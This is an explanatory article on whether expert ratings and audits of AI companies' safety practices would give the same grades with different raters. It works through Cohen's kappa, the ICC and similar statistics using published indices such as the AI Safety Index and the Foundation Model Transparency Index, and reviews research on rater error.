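# Making expert ratings of AI developers' safety practices reliable across raters

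## What does it mean for expert ratings of AI companies to be reliable?

Specialists produce expert ratings of AI companies by reading evidence about how each developer handles the risks of its models and giving scores or letter grades. Most of the evidence is in documents such as model cards, which a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, limits and test results, and safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if its models become dangerous. Some organisations also send the companies questionnaires. Roughly speaking, a rating is reliable if the grades depend on the companies and not on who did the grading.

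The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a good example of how experts rate AI companies. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered public material on nine companies, along with survey answers from five of them. It sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain they covered, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them. Other ratings are narrower. The non-profit SaferAI ranks companies' published safety frameworks, and a Stanford project scores developers on how much they disclose.

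Governments have also begun to rely on outside judgement. From January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois is the first US state to require this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Auditors in Illinois will have to say whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law rather than give a letter grade, and two competent auditors could judge the same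 evidence differently.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

If the Future of Life Institute had sent the same sheets to seven other equally qualified experts, would a company given a C+ still have received one? Researchers in medicine, psychology and education have long had the same worry about diagnoses, test scores and exam marks. They use separate terms for properties that people don't distinguish in everyday speech.

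Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same case the same score, or how close their scores are. Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between cases rather than between raters. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, describe a reliable instrument as one that can distinguish between the things it measures, and they complain that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Validity is separate from both and refers to whether a score measures what its publisher says it measures.

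A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose we know that four companies deserve safety grades of B, B, D and D. Two raters grade them in that order.

| What the raters do | Rater A | Rater B | What they achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone a C | C, C, C, C | C, C, C, C | Agreement only |
| Reward long documents | D, D, B, B | C, C, A, A | Reliability only |
| Make unrelated mistakes | A, C, C, F | C, A, F, C | Validity only, and only on average |

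If two raters give all four companies a C, they agree perfectly, but their grades don't show which companies are more careful. If instead both raters reward long documents, and rater B always grades one letter higher than rater A, they never give a company the same grade. They still separate the same two companies from the other two, so their scores reflect a real difference between the companies. But that difference is in how much the companies publish, and the safer companies get the lowest grades.

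When the two raters make unrelated mistakes, neither gives any company the right grade, and rater A's scores don't help predict rater B's. Their average still gives the correct grades of B, B, D, D, but it is valid only because the example was designed so that their errors cancel. Anyone who saw only rater A's scores would think the first company excellent and the second no better than the third. In general, the noisier a single rater's scores are, the less closely they can track anything, including safety. A rating therefore needs to be reliable, but a reliable rating can still be wrong. For example, two raters can misread the same written guide in the same way, a possibility that Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) raise in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*.

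A project that rates the policies of scientific journals resembles AI company ratings more than most medical studies do, since its raters also judge organisations by their documents. Its research plan, *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, treats agreement as the extent to which raters are interchangeable and commits the team to reporting both agreement and reliability. According to the plan, high agreement with low reliability is possible but rare. For AI companies, this combination may not be rare because of the arithmetic of yes/no criteria.

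### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement: count the cases in which both raters gave the same score and divide by the number of cases. Its weakness is luck. Two people who toss coins will match about half the time, and nobody would credit them with a shared standard. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, which now carries the name Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

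Expected agreement is the agreement the two raters would reach if each kept their own overall proportion of yeses but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Two hypothetical raters both score 100 pairs of one company and one criterion, such as whether outside experts tested the model before release. They do this once for practices that about half the companies follow and once for practices that hardly any company follows.

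| | Common practices | Rare practices |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both say no | 45 | 83 |
| Only rater A says yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only rater B says yes | 7 | 7 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Expected agreement | 50.1% | 82.8% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.13 |

With the common practices, rater A says yes 48 times and rater B 47 times. By chance they would both say yes in 0.48 × 0.47 = 22.56% of pairs and both say no in 0.52 × 0.53 = 27.56%, for a total of 50.12%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.5012) / (1 − 0.5012), or about 0.70. With the rare practices, A says yes 10 times and B 9 times. By chance they would both say yes in 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.9% of pairs and both say no in 0.90 × 0.91 = 81.9%, for a total of 82.8%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or about 0.13.

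The raters disagree on the same number of pairs, but kappa falls by more than four fifths. When almost every answer is no, two people who each say no nine times in ten will agree on most pairs even if they read nothing. That leaves only 17 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and these raters achieve two of them.

I would argue from the numbers alone that this is mostly a finding about the raters rather than a defect of kappa. The relevant numbers are those for the pairs where at least one rater said yes.

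The raters agree on 40 of the 55 such pairs for common practices, but on only two of the 17 for rare ones. They can tell that most companies do not follow a rare practice, but they hardly ever agree on which company does, which is usually what a reader of a safety rating wants to know.

The same problem occurs with real examiners. Kowalska and colleagues reanalysed the work of two veterinary eye specialists who had judged whether each eye of 60 dogs was sound enough for breeding. On left eyes the two agreed in 53 of 60 cases, or 88%, yet kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed nearly every eye. When the researchers changed the agreements to 27 passes and 26 failures and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They also recommend reporting agreement separately for each answer, calculated as twice the number of shared verdicts divided by the sum of that doubled number and the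 number of disagreements. In the original data, agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on failures. For the invented raters of rare practices, the same calculation gives 92% on "no" and 21% on "yes".

However, kappa can be unstable when yeses are rare. If the two shared yeses in the rare-practice column became shared noes, agreement would stay at 85% but kappa would drop from 0.13 to −0.08. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar scenario, with high observed agreement and a negative kappa. Kappa can also be undefined. If two graders pass everything, their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, as Jarmak (2026) shows in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. This can happen with ratings of AI companies. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the Stanford project's first edition, no company earned a point on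 18 of the 100 indicators. Two raters who correctly gave all ten companies a no on such an indicator would agree perfectly, but their kappa would be undefined.

Statisticians have offered several substitutes. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one. It is 0.70 in both columns of the table, so it does not show the difference between them. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement in a different way and gives 0.70 for the common practices and 0.82 for the rare ones, which makes the rare-practice results look better. A publisher could therefore report a coefficient of either 0.13 or 0.82 for the same 100 rare-practice scores without making an arithmetical mistake. It is more sensible to publish the four counts, since anyone can calculate all of these coefficients from them.

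What kappa measures also depends on what counts as a case. If raters score many criteria for each company and pool all the company-criterion pairs, as the Stanford team did, kappa rises when they agree that some criteria are hard to meet, as well as when they agree on which companies meet them. Suppose every company met 50 criteria and none met the other 50. Two careful raters could reach a kappa of 1 even though every company had the same total. A high pooled kappa is therefore good evidence that the raters read the criteria the same way, but weaker evidence that they can tell the companies apart.

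### Ordered grades and larger panels

Letter grades are ordered, so a B against a C is a smaller disagreement than a B against an F. Unweighted kappa treats the two disagreements as equal. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when grades are close, and the analyst chooses how quickly that credit shrinks as the grades get further apart, so a published weighted kappa is hard to interpret without its weights.

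Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of raters, for yes/no answers, ordered grades and numbers, and when some ratings are missing. This last feature matters for AI company ratings because not every expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel graded every domain. However, alpha has the same problem with rare practices as kappa, and its values on the two columns above are also the same, 0.70 and 0.13. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which extends a version of kappa for larger panels, describes the paradox as affecting all measures of this family.

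### The same order or the same grade

For numerical scores the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Applied to company ratings, the underlying model treats each score as a sum of four parts: the average over all companies, the company's own distance from that average, the rater's severity or leniency, and whatever is left over. The variance of interest is the variance between companies. What belongs in the rest of the total depends on whether the rater's severity counts as an error, and there are two answers:

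consistency ICC = company variance / (company variance + leftover variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = company variance / (company variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Suppose rater A gives four companies scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and rater B gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The companies' average scores are 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, with a variance of 1.67. The raters' own averages are 1.5 and 2.5, with a variance of 0.5. There is no residual variance, because B scores every company exactly one point higher than A does. The consistency ICC is 1.67 / 1.67 = 1.0, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.67 / 2.17, about 0.77. Liljequist and colleagues advise researchers to calculate both, since a gap between them is a sign that some raters are systematically stricter than others.

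Whether consistency or absolute agreement matters depends on how the publisher uses the scores. Consistency is enough for ranking, but comparing scores with a fixed standard requires absolute agreement. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this point about ratings of traits such as attractiveness. A published letter grade is a score against a fixed standard. In letters, rater A gives the companies B, C, D and F, while rater B gives them A, B, C and D. The rankings are identical, but only rater A fails a company. The Future of Life Institute tells its experts to grade by absolute standards, not by comparison, and its summary reports how many companies failed. Its letter grades therefore need absolute agreement, even if consistency would be enough for its ranking.

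Averaging over a panel does not remove this need. If the same experts grade every company in a domain, a strict expert lowers all the companies' scores together and the ranking stays the same. Comparisons between domains are less safe. The institute reports that existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems, is the industry's weakest domain, but that could be partly because stricter experts graded it. Comparisons over time have the same problem. A drop from a C+ to a C between editions is evidence about the company only if the panel was equally strict both times.

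The ICC also depends on which companies are in the sample. If the raters stay one point apart but the companies bunch together, so that A gives 2, 2, 1 and 1 and B gives 3, 3, 2 and 2, the company variance shrinks to 0.33 and the absolute-agreement ICC falls from 0.77 to 0.40. Conversely, a publisher could raise the coefficient by adding a few companies with very poor practices. The standard theory assumes a random sample from a large population, but the few leading AI developers are nearly the whole population. An ICC for such a group describes how well these raters separated these companies in that year, and with so few companies the estimate will be rough.

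### What counts as a good coefficient

Researchers often describe these numbers in words. The most popular scale for kappa comes from a 1977 article by Landis and Koch, which the Stanford team followed in calling its 2023 kappa of 0.67 "substantial". These labels are conventions. No calculation shows that agreement becomes inadequate below a particular value, and different scales label the same value differently. The dog examiners' kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on two others cited by Kowalska and colleagues, who call the cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary". The labels also leave out uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval around that 0.18 runs from −0.02 to 0.38, so the data are consistent with anything from no agreement beyond chance to a modest amount.

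The labels for the ICC also depend on which cut-offs a study uses. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, raters scored chatbot answers for patient safety, and the ICC for the average of three raters was 0.494. The study called this "poor", following a guide by Koo and Li. Cicchetti's cut-offs, which *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning* used for scans of repaired heel fractures, label anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "fair". The ICC for a single rater in the chatbot study was only 0.246, so readers also need to know whether a coefficient describes one rater or a panel's average to interpret its label.

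Liljequist and colleagues say that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on the intended use. The last example supports this, because the two raters disagreed on the letter grade for all four companies but still had an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.77, which is "excellent" by Cicchetti's cut-offs.

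## How much do the people who grade AI companies agree?

When two people have independently scored AI companies on yes/no questions, they have agreed on roughly 76% to 89% of answers. These figures come from studies of how much companies disclose and whether they keep public promises. The two main ratings of safety practices use finer scales, and their publishers give no comparable figure when they explain their methods.

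The Future of Life Institute publishes one set of ratings, the AI Safety Index, most recently in July 2026. SaferAI produced the other by scoring the safety frameworks of 12 companies (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

The yes/no projects include *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition of a Stanford project. It scored 13 developers on what they reveal about their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) used a similar method to check 16 companies against eight promises on matters such as security and outside testing.

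| Rating | Who scores | Scale | How the scores combine | Agreement between independent scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Seven outside experts, not all in every domain | One letter grade per domain | Average over experts, then over six domains | Individual grades confidential |
| SaferAI's framework ratings | One initial scorer per criterion, then two reviewers | Seven levels from 0% to 100% | Weighted average of 65 criteria | No independent second score |
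| Transparency Index, 2025 | Two team members | Yes/no | Number of yeses out of 100 | 89.4% |
| White House commitments study | Two team members | Yes/no | Share of 30 indicators met | 75.6% |

### Panel grades and reviewed scores

The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the experts agreed when Google DeepMind received a C for current harms in the summer 2026 index. Three Cs average 2.0 on the grade-point scale, but so do an A, a C and an F. The institute also doesn't say in the main chapters of its report how many of the seven experts graded each domain. Low averages are a little more informative, since nobody can grade below an F, but they still leave room for disagreement. For example, a D+ and two Fs average 0.43, which is an F.

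The experts' published comments give some idea of where they differed. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. These reviewers had the same evidence but disagreed about what a lack of evidence means. All three companies got an F, so the disagreement may not have affected their final grades much. On risk assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for deceptive and misaligned behaviour. Both companies got a C+.

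The institute designed the index to allow such differences. It gives the experts a list of relevant laws for each domain but tells them the list is not an official rubric. The experts also choose how to weight the indicators, which can produce large gaps between their grades. Suppose a company deserves a B (3.0) for its internal testing and a D (1.0) for its work with outside testers. An expert who puts three quarters of the weight on internal testing gives it a 2.5, and one who puts three quarters on outside testing gives it a 1.5. Their grades are a full letter apart even though they agree about every fact and indicator. The institute acknowledges "an inherent tension" between this discretion and consistency across the panel.

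Since the institute averages the individual grades, it could also publish their spread, or an agreement coefficient for each domain, without naming the graders. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a panel whose agreement couldn't be calculated because the researchers had not kept each rater's scores. The panel scored AI vendors from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, and the paper recommends that such panels report an ICC or Krippendorff's alpha.

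SaferAI's ratings raise a different problem. One researcher scored all the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained.

This procedure can't produce an agreement figure, because that requires at least two scores given independently. A reviewer who reads a score of 50% and the reasons for it only has to decide whether 50% is defensible. Two people who would have chosen 25% and 75% on their own might both accept it. After several rounds of revision, the team agrees on nearly everything because of the procedure itself. The review probably removed mistakes and may well have improved the scores, but it doesn't show what scores a second team would have given. Stelling and colleagues accept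 that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage satisfies a criterion.

The division of labour also makes some of SaferAI's results harder to interpret. A company that matched the industry's best performer on each criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% to 54% on the other three dimensions. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. That is plausible, but a governance scorer who gave high scores more freely could have produced the same pattern. The reviewers' comparisons between companies might not have revealed this, because the same person scored governance for all of them.

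SaferAI publishes its criteria, the passages it relied on and its reasons for every score, so another team could repeat the scoring without looking at the original scores. A random tenth of the pairs (78) would be enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about ten percentage points. An independent check would be especially useful for G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that ranked third, because the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

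### Two scorers and yes/no questions

The Transparency Index has the longest record of published agreement. Two members of the team independently score every company on every indicator, then discuss their differences and settle on one answer. They agreed on 85.2% of company-indicator pairs in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, when they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 pairs. Wang and colleagues used much the same procedure for the White House promises, and their two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 pairs, or 75.6%.

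The Stanford team's kappa of 0.67 was for 2023. The companies' final scores show roughly how often the scorers said yes, which makes it possible to estimate kappa for the other cases. In the White House study, the average company met 53.3% of the indicators. If both scorers said yes at that rate, they would agree by chance 0.533 × 0.533 + 0.467 × 0.467 = 50.2% of the time, and kappa would be (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51.

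This is only an estimate from the final scores, because an exact calculation would need each scorer's own share of yeses before the discussion. The result doesn't depend much on those shares. If both scorers said yes 40% of the time, kappa would be 0.49. If one scorer was the more generous in all 117 disagreements, and the two scorers' average share of yeses was still 53.3%, kappa would be 0.54. For the 2023 Transparency Index, the same method gives 0.68, close to the published 0.67.

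*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) is the middle edition of the index. The table includes estimates for it and for the 2025 edition.

| Study | Companies | Who gathered the evidence | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, 2023 | 10 | The team | 85.2% | 0.67 (published) |
| Transparency Index, 2024 | 14 | The companies | 85.3% | About 0.70 (estimate) |
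| Transparency Index, 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six | 89.4% | 0.75 to 0.78 (estimate) |
| White House commitments study | 16 | The team | 75.6% | About 0.51 (estimate) |

The 2025 estimate is a range because the companies' scores rose after the independent scoring. The lower value uses the average before that rise, about 31%, and the higher value uses the final average, about 41%.

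Wang and colleagues call their 75.6% "substantial agreement". On Landis and Koch's scale, that label requires a kappa above 0.60, and a kappa of 0.51 is only "moderate".

Some of the agreement in the White House study probably comes from questions with obvious answers. At least 14 of the 16 companies met each of seven indicators, such as reporting what a model can do, and no more than three companies met each of another five. Those 12 indicators account for 192 of the 480 company-indicator pairs. If the scorers agreed on all 192, they agreed on only 171 of the other 288, or 59%. Companies met about half of the other indicators, so two people who answered at random would have agreed on 50%.

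This is the worst case, since the scorers may well have also disagreed about some of the lopsided indicators. Four of those indicators concern watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated images and audio, and the team often gave companies these points because their models don't produce images or audio. Two scorers could easily have handled those cases differently.

The White House scorers agreed less than the Stanford ones, which Wang and colleagues blame mainly on the ambiguous wording of the promises, along with differences in how much detail the companies published. They took the text of their indicators directly from the promises, some of which are very broad. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children". Meta works with child-protection organisations, but it also encrypts messages in a way that prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material in them. The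 team gave Meta the point because they had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. The promise is vague enough that an equally careful scorer could have withheld it.

Scorers can also disagree because one of them has missed a document. The Stanford team reported both causes in 2023, when it had to search for the evidence itself. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to submit reports addressing each one. Agreement rose by only a tenth of a percentage point. It should have risen noticeably if missed documents had caused most of the disagreements, so I take this as a sign that interpretation was the bigger problem. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the set of companies changed and the average score rose from 37 to 58.

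Agreement rose by about four percentage points in 2025, after the team had revised its indicators. It kept only nine unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Under one of the old indicators, a developer earned a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". The replacement requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. The rise is three times its standard error if we treat the pairs as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Sharper wording is a plausible explanation, but the team had also had two more rounds of practice.

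All of these scorers belonged to the teams whose criteria they applied, and Wang and colleagues also refined their criteria as disagreements came up. The scorers therefore had many chances to develop a common understanding. Newcomers who had only the published definitions might agree less often.

### What the disagreements mean for a company's total

Most readers look at a company's total, where disagreements on single indicators partly cancel out. The two White House scorers disagreed on an average of 7.3 of the 30 indicators for each company. If each disagreement was equally likely to go either way, their totals for a company would typically differ by about the square root of 7.3, which is two or three indicators, or 7 to 10 percentage points.

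A difference of this size hardly matters for comparing OpenAI (83.3%) with Apple (13.3%), but it matters a great deal near the top of the ranking, where Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%) are each one indicator from the next. A single scorer could not have ranked these three with any confidence. The discussion between the authors may have helped, but measuring how much would require a second team to score and discuss the same evidence.

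The same calculation for the 2025 Transparency Index gives a typical difference between the two scorers of about 3.3 points out of 100. That is also about the average gap between neighbouring companies in the middle of the ranking, where seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have scores between 26 and 46. If one scorer was consistently stricter than the other, the differences between their scores would be larger, up to 10.6 points for the average company.

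After the two scorers settle their disagreements, the companies can respond. In 2023, eight of the ten companies contested some of their scores and gained an average of 1.25 points. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated information on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points and finished on 66. These increases are much larger than the typical difference between two scorers. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. The companies' corrections may well make the scores more accurate, but the 89.4% agreement rate applies to the scores before the companies replied.

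The agreement rate is also a poor measure of errors in gathering the evidence. For the six companies that did not submit reports in 2025, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. For the average company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators. The team added this information to the files before scoring, but other projects may not run a second search.

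A large number of scored answers can make evidence of agreement between raters look stronger than it is. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scores the transparency of 39 models on 21 questions, or 819 answers in all. Only 13 developers made those models, and models from the same developer probably share much of their documentation. The three Google models and the two OpenAI models in the benchmark's top ten all score 31 out of 42. A scorer who misreads one developer's documents may repeat the mistake for each of its models. If two people scored all 819 answers, their agreement rate would rest on far fewer than 819 independent judgements.

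### When different organisations rate the same companies

Organisations sometimes rank the same two companies in opposite orders. SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that scores companies on a wider range of safety practices, ranks Google DeepMind far above Meta, and so does the AI Safety Index. An earlier assessment of companies' safety policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge also put Google DeepMind ahead.

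| Rating | What it covers | Google DeepMind or Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Commitments in published safety frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | A wider range of safety practices | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Six domains, from risk assessment to public messaging | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Leverhulme Centre | Company safety policies | 75% | 48% |
| White House commitments study | Promises made to the White House | 76.7% | 66.7% |

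Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking is so small that ordinary differences in judgement could reverse it. SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight, and Meta's dimension scores average 21.25%, against 20.5% for Google DeepMind. Raising one score from 25% to 50% adds 25 / 65 = 0.38 percentage points to the total if the criterion has average weight. Two or three such changes would put Google DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues say that the boundary between these two levels is not always sharp.

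AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, a gap too large to explain in this way. Stelling and colleagues argue that the ratings measure different things. SaferAI looks only at what a company commits to in its framework. Other ratings also count safety research and model cards. Meta's framework describes concrete ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

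They conclude that the assessments complement each other. This seems reasonable for Meta and Google DeepMind, but one could say the same of almost any two ratings that disagree. A reader who wants to know which company is more careful still gets two different answers.

Ratings can differ even more when they cover less similar subjects. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 Transparency Index, the highest score in the project's history, but it met only 16 of the 30 White House indicators.

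Two groups can also rate the same model differently when they apply the same criteria. The 2023 Transparency Index gave 53 points out of 100 to BLOOM-Z, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration. EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, then published a critique by Nathan Lambert and three co-authors, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, which rescored BLOOM-Z at 85%.

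The critics had several objections:

- **Missed evidence.** The index gave BLOOM-Z no point for disclosing who owned the computers that trained it, although the model's paper contains this information and its documentation links to the paper.
- **Licence terms.** The critics argued that the model's licence already sets out which uses it permits and forbids. They counted at least seven points that BLOOM-Z had wrongly lost over such matters.
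- **Questions that don't apply.** BigScience released a model for others to download and did not run a commercial service. The critics found more than ten questions that made no sense for such a project, including several on how the developer handles user data.

The Stanford team told critics that it would award some of the points on user data if a developer stated that it did not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to require a statement of what was obvious from the nature of the project. Both sides knew the facts but disagreed about whether a developer that had not stated them should be scored as a "no".

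If the critics' 85% covers all 100 indicators, they answered yes to 85, compared with 53 in the published scores. They therefore changed at least 32 answers and agreed with the published scores on at most 68%. Chance agreement would be 0.53 × 0.85 + 0.47 × 0.15 = 52.1%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is at most 0.33. The two Stanford scorers had reached a kappa of 0.67 across all ten companies.

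This is not a fair test of the index as a whole. The critics had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, they knew the published scores, and they picked a model they believed the index had treated badly. A neutral team would probably have ended up closer to the original score. Still, several of their objections are about specific documents that anyone can check, and the dispute remained after a round of corrections in which Hugging Face contested some of the model's scores before publication. The critics also proposed that the index show disagreements between its scorers as error bars. That would be an improvement, although error bars based on two members of the same team would not have covered a gap of 32 points.

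Investors have the same problem with ratings of how companies treat the environment, their workers and their shareholders. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies that sell such ratings. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. The researchers sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories so that they could divide the disagreement into three parts:

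| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share | A possible example from AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same topic in different ways | 56% | One rating counts a licence as a usage policy and another does not |
| Scope | Agencies cover different topics | 38% | One rating includes safety research and another looks only at frameworks |
| Weights | Agencies give the same topics different importance | 6% | One expert cares more about internal testing and another about outside testing |

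If a similar split held for AI companies, publishers that agreed on which topics to cover and how much each should count would still produce ratings that disagreed a good deal. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall view of a firm seemed to influence the firm's scores in particular categories, which contributed to the measurement disagreement.

It isn't clear how well the percentages apply to grades of AI companies. The agencies rated hundreds of firms in many industries, using indicators with fixed weights. Experts on the AI Safety Index choose their own weights, so differences in weights could account for more of their disagreement.

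The AI Safety Index's domain on safety frameworks gives a rough idea of how far two ratings agree when they cover the same topics. For this domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's set of indicators and some of its evidence, but its own experts did the grading. Both organisations have scored the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they put nine of the ten pairs of companies in the same order. The exception is again Meta and Google DeepMind. The gap between those two is smaller in this domain (C and C−) than in the overall index (C and D+), which fits the idea that scope explains part of the disagreement. However, the two organisations worked at different times. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for example, while the institute collected evidence until June 2026, by which time several companies had revised their frameworks.

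## What errors do expert raters make, and do their standards shift over time?

Most of what psychologists know about raters' errors comes from workplaces, where two supervisors often rate the same worker. Rating a worker resembles grading an AI company because a supervisor sees only part of the work, has to judge qualities such as leadership that nobody can count, and usually knows the worker's reputation. But supervisors have a big advantage over people who grade AI companies, because they can watch the work for months.

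### How closely do two supervisors agree?

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled 40 samples covering 14,650 workers. When two supervisors rated the same workers' overall performance, their ratings correlated at 0.52 on average, but when one supervisor rated the same workers twice, the two sets correlated at 0.81.

These two figures can be read roughly as shares of the variation in one supervisor's ratings: 52% is common to both supervisors, 29% (0.81 − 0.52) is stable but specific to one supervisor, and 19% changes from one occasion to the next. Lasting differences in how the supervisors see the workers therefore make up about 60% of the variation they don't share. If an expert grades an AI company twice and gives the same grade both times, that is very little evidence of what grade another expert would give.

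The average of 0.52 may be too low. *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability of supervisory performance ratings* (Zhou, Sackett and colleagues, 2024) pooled 132 samples and found an average of 0.65. Most of the workers in the 1996 analysis came from a single large study, and Zhou and colleagues used a method that stops the largest studies from dominating. They found averages of 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers, and they advise against using one figure for all jobs. Judging how a company handles its risks is probably more like judging a manager than a machine operator, so 0.57 seems the better guide.

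Supervisors also agree less when their ratings affect decisions such as pay and promotion. The correlation between their ratings averages about 0.61 when researchers collect them for a study and 0.45 when employers collect them for such decisions. Supervisors may give a high rating to motivate someone or to stay on good terms with their team, regardless of performance, and these motives differ from one supervisor to another.

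Published grades of AI companies have consequences. The Future of Life Institute reduces the pressure on its experts by choosing people without conflicts of interest and keeping their individual grades confidential. The auditors whom developers will hire under the Illinois law will be more like the supervisor deciding on a promotion. Even if an academic trial of an audit method found high agreement, paid auditors using the same method might agree less.

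Some psychologists deny that these correlations measure reliability. Murphy and DeShon argued in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000) that differences between supervisors are systematic, not random error as is usually assumed. Two supervisors may see a worker in different situations or care about different parts of the job, so a low correlation may reflect real knowledge that only one of them has. The correlation can also make ratings look better than they are, because it doesn't fall when one supervisor is stricter than the other, and it rises when both share a prejudice.

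Schmidt et al. (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that the correlations do indicate reliability. They thought the objection went too far, since it would rule out the traditional measurement models for job ratings and other measures. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that their critics were defending assumptions the field had abandoned. They recommended generalizability theory, which estimates separately how much of the variation comes from raters, occasions and other sources.

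This dispute matters less for ratings of AI companies than it might seem, because someone who asks whether another panel would have given the same grade wants to know about every difference between experts, whatever its cause. The cause matters when a publisher tries to address those differences, since training may help an expert who misunderstood the scale but shouldn't change the mind of one who noticed something the others missed.

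### Severity and central tendency

Severity is a rater's general tendency to score lower than other raters, and leniency is the opposite. Central tendency is the habit of keeping scores near the middle of the scale. If three companies deserve an A, a C and an F, a severe rater might give them a B, a D and an F, while a rater with a central tendency might give them a B, a C and a D.

Both habits make the companies look more alike in this example. Central tendency always has this effect, but severity has it only because the scale has a floor. The severe rater lowered the first two companies by a letter but could not lower the third, which was already at the bottom of the scale. The floor matters in the AI Safety Index, where 18 of the 54 domain grades in the summer 2026 edition are Fs, because strict graders have little room to show which of the weakest companies is worst.

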